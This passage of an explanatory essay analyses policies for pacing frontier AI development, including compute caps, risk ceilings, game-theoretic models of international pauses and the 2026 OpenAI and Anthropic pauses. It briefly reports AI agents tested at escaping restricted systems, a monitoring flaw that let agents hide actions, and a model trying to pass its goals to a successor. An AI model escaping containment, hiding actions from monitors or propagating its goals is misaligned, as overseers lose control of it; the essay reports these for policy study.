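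An agreement in advance might appeal to people who disagree about what will happen, because those who expect no dangerous acceleration would also expect the threshold never to take effect. IFP wants rules that target serious and irreversible harm, don't slow the spread of existing AI, and are worth having even if the danger never appears. It also wants them to avoid penalising cautious companies or creating a regulator that others could easily misuse.

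The plan permits a lot of progress. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released in 2026, markedly increased AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. IFP worries about jumps like that happening every week or every day, and says a rule could prevent this while still letting AI improve much faster than it does now. IFP therefore doesn't estimate the delay, which would be zero if nobody crossed a threshold.

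IFP would leave the thresholds to guidelines from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for AI testing, which would get at least $84 million a year and could place staff inside frontier companies. Officials would need to know how companies divide their compute, how often people check the AI's work, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones. IFP wants companies to publish this information but opposes a law that would force them to. It would make disclosure compulsory mainly for risk management and incidents. Voluntary publication fits badly with thresholds, because a company close to a threshold would have the strongest reason to stop publishing. Officials would then depend largely on what CAISI's staff were allowed to see.

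Timing is another difficulty. Officials have to notice that a company has crossed a threshold, agree that it has, and respond while automated research continues. If capabilities are doubling every few months, a six-month argument over the evidence could use up most of the warning time.

### Why the AI Futures Project cooled on risk ceilings

A monthly risk ceiling limits danger directly rather than the speed of research. In the version the AI Futures Project described in August, several independent organisations would have employee-level access to each company. Each would estimate the chance that the company's plans for a coming period would cause a catastrophe, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. A company that went over the ceiling would have to change its plans.

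The group's example allows each of three companies an average risk of about 1% a month. The maximum for any one month would be higher, because the early part of the takeoff might be less dangerous than the later part. The group admits that even 1% is enormously high. The US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and 1% a month is nearly 14,000 times that hourly risk. A safer target might also require a longer delay than a government would accept, as Gan's model shows.

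In August the group considered this the ideal system if governments could run it well, because it gives companies a reason to do whatever makes them safer. A company might choose a method that needs ten times as much compute but lets people follow the model's reasoning. If the company caught a model trying to pass its goals on to its successor, it would have to withdraw that model, whereas a compute cap would let the company continue at the permitted speed. Companies could also move faster when they had good evidence of safety.

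But the August proposal already listed serious problems. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. Corruption would be easier to spot with a compute limit, because the limit is the same for every company. Monthly estimates might also discourage research that makes AI safer only in the long run.

By November these objections had become the group's main argument. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a closely related system, in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of causing a catastrophe won't cause one. Auditors would have to rely on disputed judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects the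 auditors to give in, so dangerous development would go ahead with official approval.

Westover also thinks blocking dangerous models would come too late. A company's methods can be dangerous before it builds a model with them, because someone else may steal them. Even a government that knew exactly where the danger began might not be able to stop development in time if it waited until that point to act.

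Amodei disagrees about the remedy and prefers blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland and Dean note that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger also favours blocking a company's internal use of its models over reallocating compute. Blocking can be based on what a particular model does, unlike a compute cap. It is also less wasteful if models turn out to be safe, because a compute cap slows safe and dangerous progress alike.

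The August and November positions are compatible, since a system can be ideal in principle and still be a poor choice for governments that don't know how to run it. Westover's argument is strongest against relying on safety assessments alone. A government could still use them to stop a plainly dangerous model while a compute cap slowed everything else. The government could relax the cap if researchers learned how to prove that highly capable models were safe.

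## Could a pause hold between rival companies and states?

A compute cap or a waiting period binds only the companies under the government that imposes it, and those companies have rivals abroad. A government may agree that slowing down is safer and still press ahead because it expects everyone else to. Whether a pause can hold depends on what each side would gain by breaking it and how soon the other side would notice.

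### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often compare the race to AGI to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the comparison may make the problem look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. One of them estimates the risk of extinction at 50% if it builds first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

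If the rival will rush, the country should rush too, because winning would both lower the risk and lead to a world it prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, and leading the world that survives may not be worth that added risk.

Carlsmith doesn't score the outcomes, so the scores here are illustrative. Each country values a world it leads at 100 and extinction at 0. If neither rushes, each values the resulting world at the average of a world it leads and one its rival leads. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first. The example assumes that both countries see the risks the same way.

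| What happens | Score if a rival-led world is worth 0 | Score if a rival-led world is worth 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 45 | 63 |
| The country rushes and its rival goes slowly | 50 | 50 |
| Both rush | 25 | 33 |
| The country goes slowly and its rival rushes | 0 | 16 |

If governments value a rival-led world at 0, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because rushing scores higher whether the rival rushes or goes slowly. If they value it at 40, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which each side does best by matching the other's pace. Both sides going slowly can then last if both expect it, and so can both rushing. The game changes at a value of about 11, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma only for governments that think losing is almost as bad as extinction.

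A stag hunt still requires trust. With the scores in the last column, a country should go slowly only if it is at least 57% confident that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling, because a government that announces its rival will obviously cheat gives that rival a reason to cheat.

The game looks much worse if one side doesn't believe in the danger. A government that put all three extinction risks at 1% would score 99 by rushing alone. It would score about 69 whether both sides raced or both held back, so it would have no reason to want an agreement.

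### What changes if a breakthrough seems close?

If leaders believe that automated research is about to produce a breakthrough, the scores change in two opposing ways.

A sudden breakthrough makes rushing more dangerous because it leaves less time to make the new system safe. If the risks of 50% and 60% rise to 70% and 80%, a country that rushes alone scores 30 instead of 50. It then needs only 25% confidence that its rival will go slowly to justify doing the same.

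But a breakthrough also leaves no time to respond to cheating. While progress is gradual, a country that catches its rival cheating can rejoin the race on roughly even terms and score 33, the same as if it had raced from the start, so it loses nothing by trying restraint first, however little it trusts the other side. If the rival could reach superintelligence before anyone noticed, the country would score 16, and its choice would depend on trust again. Automated research makes an undetected breakthrough more likely, because a secret search needs few people and may show no results until it succeeds.

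Leaders who expect and fear a breakthrough in AI have more reason to agree to a pause, while those who expect one without fearing it see only a bigger reward for getting there first.

Companies face the same problem. Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, and they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) quotes Benton's resignation post and reports that Amodei wants the US government to consider antitrust waivers so that American companies can legally coordinate on safety standards.

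Within one country, the government can make restraint compulsory for every company. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, at least compared with international agreements, because no body has that kind of authority over states.

### How long can a leader stop alone?

A company or country that is ahead can pause until its rivals catch up, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", but the leads are short. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) cites Amodei's estimate that only a few months usually separate the top US companies, and that their lead over Chinese models rarely exceeds six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project uses a lead of four to eight months in its worked example, but thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that had paused.

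Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains how the second figure can be so much longer than the first. A follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for instance from published methods or leaks. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn. If *G* is the gap in capability, *a* the speed of the follower's own research and δ the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader, it catches a halted leader after

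ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

If the leader halts with a six-month lead, a follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months. For the lead to last 12 months, about 80% of the follower's progress at the time of the halt must come from the leader. Gan derives this share from the AI Futures Project's two figures, and nobody has measured it.

Gan then adds the follower to the takeoff model that produced the earlier estimates for a single laboratory. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 29% if the leader stops for 12 months and does only safety research, and to 27% if both countries stop for those 12 months. An agreement therefore adds little in the first year. Its main advantage is that the pause can continue after that, when a leader acting alone would lose its lead.

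A leader that slows down instead of stopping can stay ahead for much longer. In Gan's model, the leader can do this by putting just under 1% of its compute into capability research, because the follower's research is only about 13% as fast as the leader's at full speed. But the gap still shrinks, so the leader can stop for less time later, when stopping might be more useful.

Some domestic rules can backfire when a rival keeps racing. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and a rule that only older models may do AI research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader most near the end of the takeoff, so the less careful follower catches up when AI is most dangerous. Fixing the shares of compute at 5% for capability research and 25% for safety lowers the risk to 41%. A government that can't restrain its rival would therefore do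 better with fixed compute shares, even though the other two rules reduce the leader's own risk.

The leader can also try to lengthen its lead. Amodei supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. This suggests that protecting secrets would help more than restricting chips, but Gan doesn't estimate how hard either would be, and governments may find it easier to block chip shipments than to prevent leaks.

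### Why is an agreement harder to keep as time passes?

Suppose the United States and China both stop capability research but continue safety research and keep installing chips. The leader's visible lead stays the same, but in Gan's main example compute doubles every six months, so it grows 16-fold in two years. A follower that began to cheat then could do research much faster than at the start of the pause, and would reach the leader's frozen level in 5.7 months instead of 12. The leader would have less than half as long to find out and respond.

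Gan uses scores to work out how much monitoring this requires. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the other side doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if they race. A country that cheats is therefore no better off when its chance *q* of being caught in time satisfies

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* = 2.5,

which gives a *q* of about 32%. Inspectors can deter cheating without being likely to catch it. But when the follower needs less time to catch up, inspectors must work faster to have the same 32% chance, and inspections cost money.

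| Month of a 36-month pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, compared with the start | Is the agreement still worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.4 times | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.7 times | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 2.1 times | No |

At month 18.9, monitoring begins to cost more than either country gains by avoiding a race. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, when too little of the pause would remain for a country that cheated to catch up before the leader resumed. If it cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. If the leader needed two months to restart its research after a warning, the agreement would be worth its cost only until month 10.9.

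More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for an agreement at Gan's basic monitoring cost. If the countries were equally advanced, one that cheated would take the lead immediately, and an agreement could hold only if a short lead was not enough to win.

A long pause could greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation, the risk falls to 7% after a mutual pause of 24 months and to 2.3% after 36 months. These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes its takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect people from the other country's AI. If the follower instead goes on to complete its own takeoff, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%. A pause may therefore achieve little unless the safety research reaches both countries. Requiring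 the follower to match the leader's safety research would also help the agreement last, until month 25.5 in the main example.

A shorter pause with a fixed end might be easier to keep. At month 18 of a 24-month pause, a follower would need 7.1 months to catch up but would have only six before the leader restarted. On these figures, two countries might keep a 24-month pause at a monitoring cost that would make a 36-month pause fail, but they would have to accept a 7% risk instead of 2.3%.

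The AI Futures Project's preferred plan is much more ambitious. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. That five-year pause far exceeds the limit in Gan's main example. Growing compute shortens the response time, so the most direct remedy would be to stop adding chips, although secret improvements in methods could still shorten it. Carlsmith mentions a harsher option, in which countries build data centres that the other side can easily attack if cooperation breaks down.

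Gan calls the numbers illustrative, and the dates depend heavily on the inputs. In the main example, the governments believe the danger is lower than it is in the simulation. An agreement is more valuable when the danger is greater, but it can also be harder to enforce. If the governments believed the simulation's figures, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than enter a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. Enough safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, but the agreement's benefits then outweigh its drawbacks only until month 10.4.

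Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader counts as winning. In the model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still completes the takeoff first after it restarts. Cheating therefore helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful, for example in a military confrontation.

### What stopped in 2026?

No treaty has tested whether a pause could hold between rival companies and states. The pauses of 2026 were short, and each company decided on its own when to stop and restart.

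| Pause | What stopped | What continued | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release | Some research, under stricter controls | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, largest planned run | One very large reinforcement-learning run | Smaller training runs and tests | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | Exercises in which agents tried to escape from restricted systems | 11 days, until 1 October |
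| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model and general release of new frontier models | Smaller research projects, safety work and sales of existing models | At least six weeks for pretraining |

OpenAI's summer pause followed a security incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier company had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks. The company also stopped its frontier models from running code or using the internet in its research clusters, then allowed projects to resume one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that safety work moved to more secure systems first, and that many Astra projects were still waiting to move in mid-August.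 Stricter monitoring used extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the compute being monitored.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the large run had restarted and that the company was still holding back some smaller experiments. Neither post names an outside body that checked what had stopped. OpenAI said in a separate statement that the pause "did not halt all research".

OpenAI's September pause began after a research model got limited access to the internet. During the pause, the company blocked internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of its systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

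OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had stopped in response would have waited three weeks longer than OpenAI without knowing it. On 22 October, METR and the safety group Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Treaty inspectors would also face this problem, since they would probably rely on the same kind of records.

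Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported Anthropic's delay on 30 November. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to work such as security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal. Amodei acknowledges that continuing smaller experiments will make up for part of the delay, and says Anthropic will extend it if security has not improved enough by January. But Anthropic decides what counts as enough, and outsiders can't yet check its dates.

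Competitors kept releasing models after OpenAI paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, as Freedom Bunker notes. Anthropic had itself held back its Mythos model from February to June that year. Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

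These cases show that companies will sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long pause for everyone's benefit, because these companies worked on their own security problems during the time. Fixing those problems protects the companies from theft, lawsuits and embarrassment as well as making the public safer.

### Who wants to stop, and for how long?

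Amodei wants companies to slow down without stopping. He hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and insists that China must not overtake the United States. These aims are hard to combine, because he estimates the American lead at six to 12 months. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits within that lead, but a slowdown of two years does not, unless China slows down too or falls further behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, but he doubts that moderate caution will be enough to make superintelligence safe.

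The AI Futures Project also wants to keep America's lead if negotiations fail, but would pause first. In the stag hunt, pausing first is a way to show a doubtful partner that cooperation is possible. It risks part of the lead, and by Gan's figures the United States would have less than a year to find out whether that partner will cooperate. Lifland thinks the group's main goal should be to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely.

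The draft treaty by Scher and his colleagues at MIRI depends much less on anyone's lead because it also limits chips and research. It therefore addresses the cause of Gan's shrinking response time, but inspectors would have to keep it working for far longer than any pause Gan examines.

Häggström also wants development to stop, and dismisses Anthropic's 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude goes through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a critical level of capability. Even if each wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days.

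Hours after Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, according to UA.News. President Trump opposes a slowdown, and without his support a mandatory waiting period, antitrust waivers and a treaty with China would all be very difficult to obtain.

China's choice matters just as much to the plans that depend on an agreement. If its leaders see AI mainly as a contest for power, they may treat an American pause as a chance to catch up. If they fear losing control of AI too, the same pause could lead them to negotiate. Carlsmith's point about self-fulfilling predictions applies here, because American leaders who assume China would race ahead will never find out whether it would negotiate.

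Other critics suspect that Anthropic's motives are commercial. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's second essay appeared 11 days after the company's shares began trading, and that its main products had come out on schedule. The shares rose about 7% the morning the essay appeared, but index funds also had to buy them that day, so the essay may not explain the rise. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that strict rules favour companies that can afford many lawyers and would let the leading companies shut out newcomers.

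A rule that profits Anthropic can still make people safer, so the company's motives don't determine whether a slowdown is wise, but they are a good reason not to let it judge its own compliance. The delay probably hurt Anthropic's business, since its prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

### What would enforcement cost?

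A company can stop on its own without power over anyone else, but stopping everyone requires an authority that can inspect data centres and punish those that refuse. Carlsmith is most worried that international restraint will concentrate power in this way, or let authoritarian states gain ground. He doubts that people should want a world government with a monopoly on force, even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI. States can leave or defy weaker arrangements, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Chemical Weapons Convention and export controls.

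Exempting safety research from a pause would further concentrate access to powerful AI. Someone would have to decide who may work with the most capable models, and those people would have access that the law denied to everyone else. Shutting down all AI development would avoid this, but it would also stop much of the research that the pause was meant to give time for.

Enforcement also becomes more intrusive as methods improve. The MIRI draft treaty would allow up to 16 advanced chips in one place without monitoring. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Keeping the same level of control would then mean tracking individual chips. If Byrnes is right that one gaming chip could eventually train human-level AI, inspectors would have to look inside homes. Once AI can do the research, officials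 would also want to monitor what people ask existing models to do.

Inspections can also threaten national security. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. Gan does not count this risk among the monitoring costs. If it doubled the real cost of monitoring, the agreement in Gan's main example would never begin.

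Le Pogam complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does address part of this, since he wants any power to block a model to follow a well-defined administrative process, so that officials can't make arbitrary decisions in secret. Lifland sees many huge problems with giving the government this power, but thinks it is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own interests.

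A fixed end date would limit how long officials held emergency powers and give anyone who cheated near the end less time to benefit. But the pause might expire before researchers had solved the safety problem. Carlsmith supports building the capacity to slow AI down, but thinks the available ways of doing it could turn out to be worse than going ahead, even while a significant risk of losing control of AI remained.
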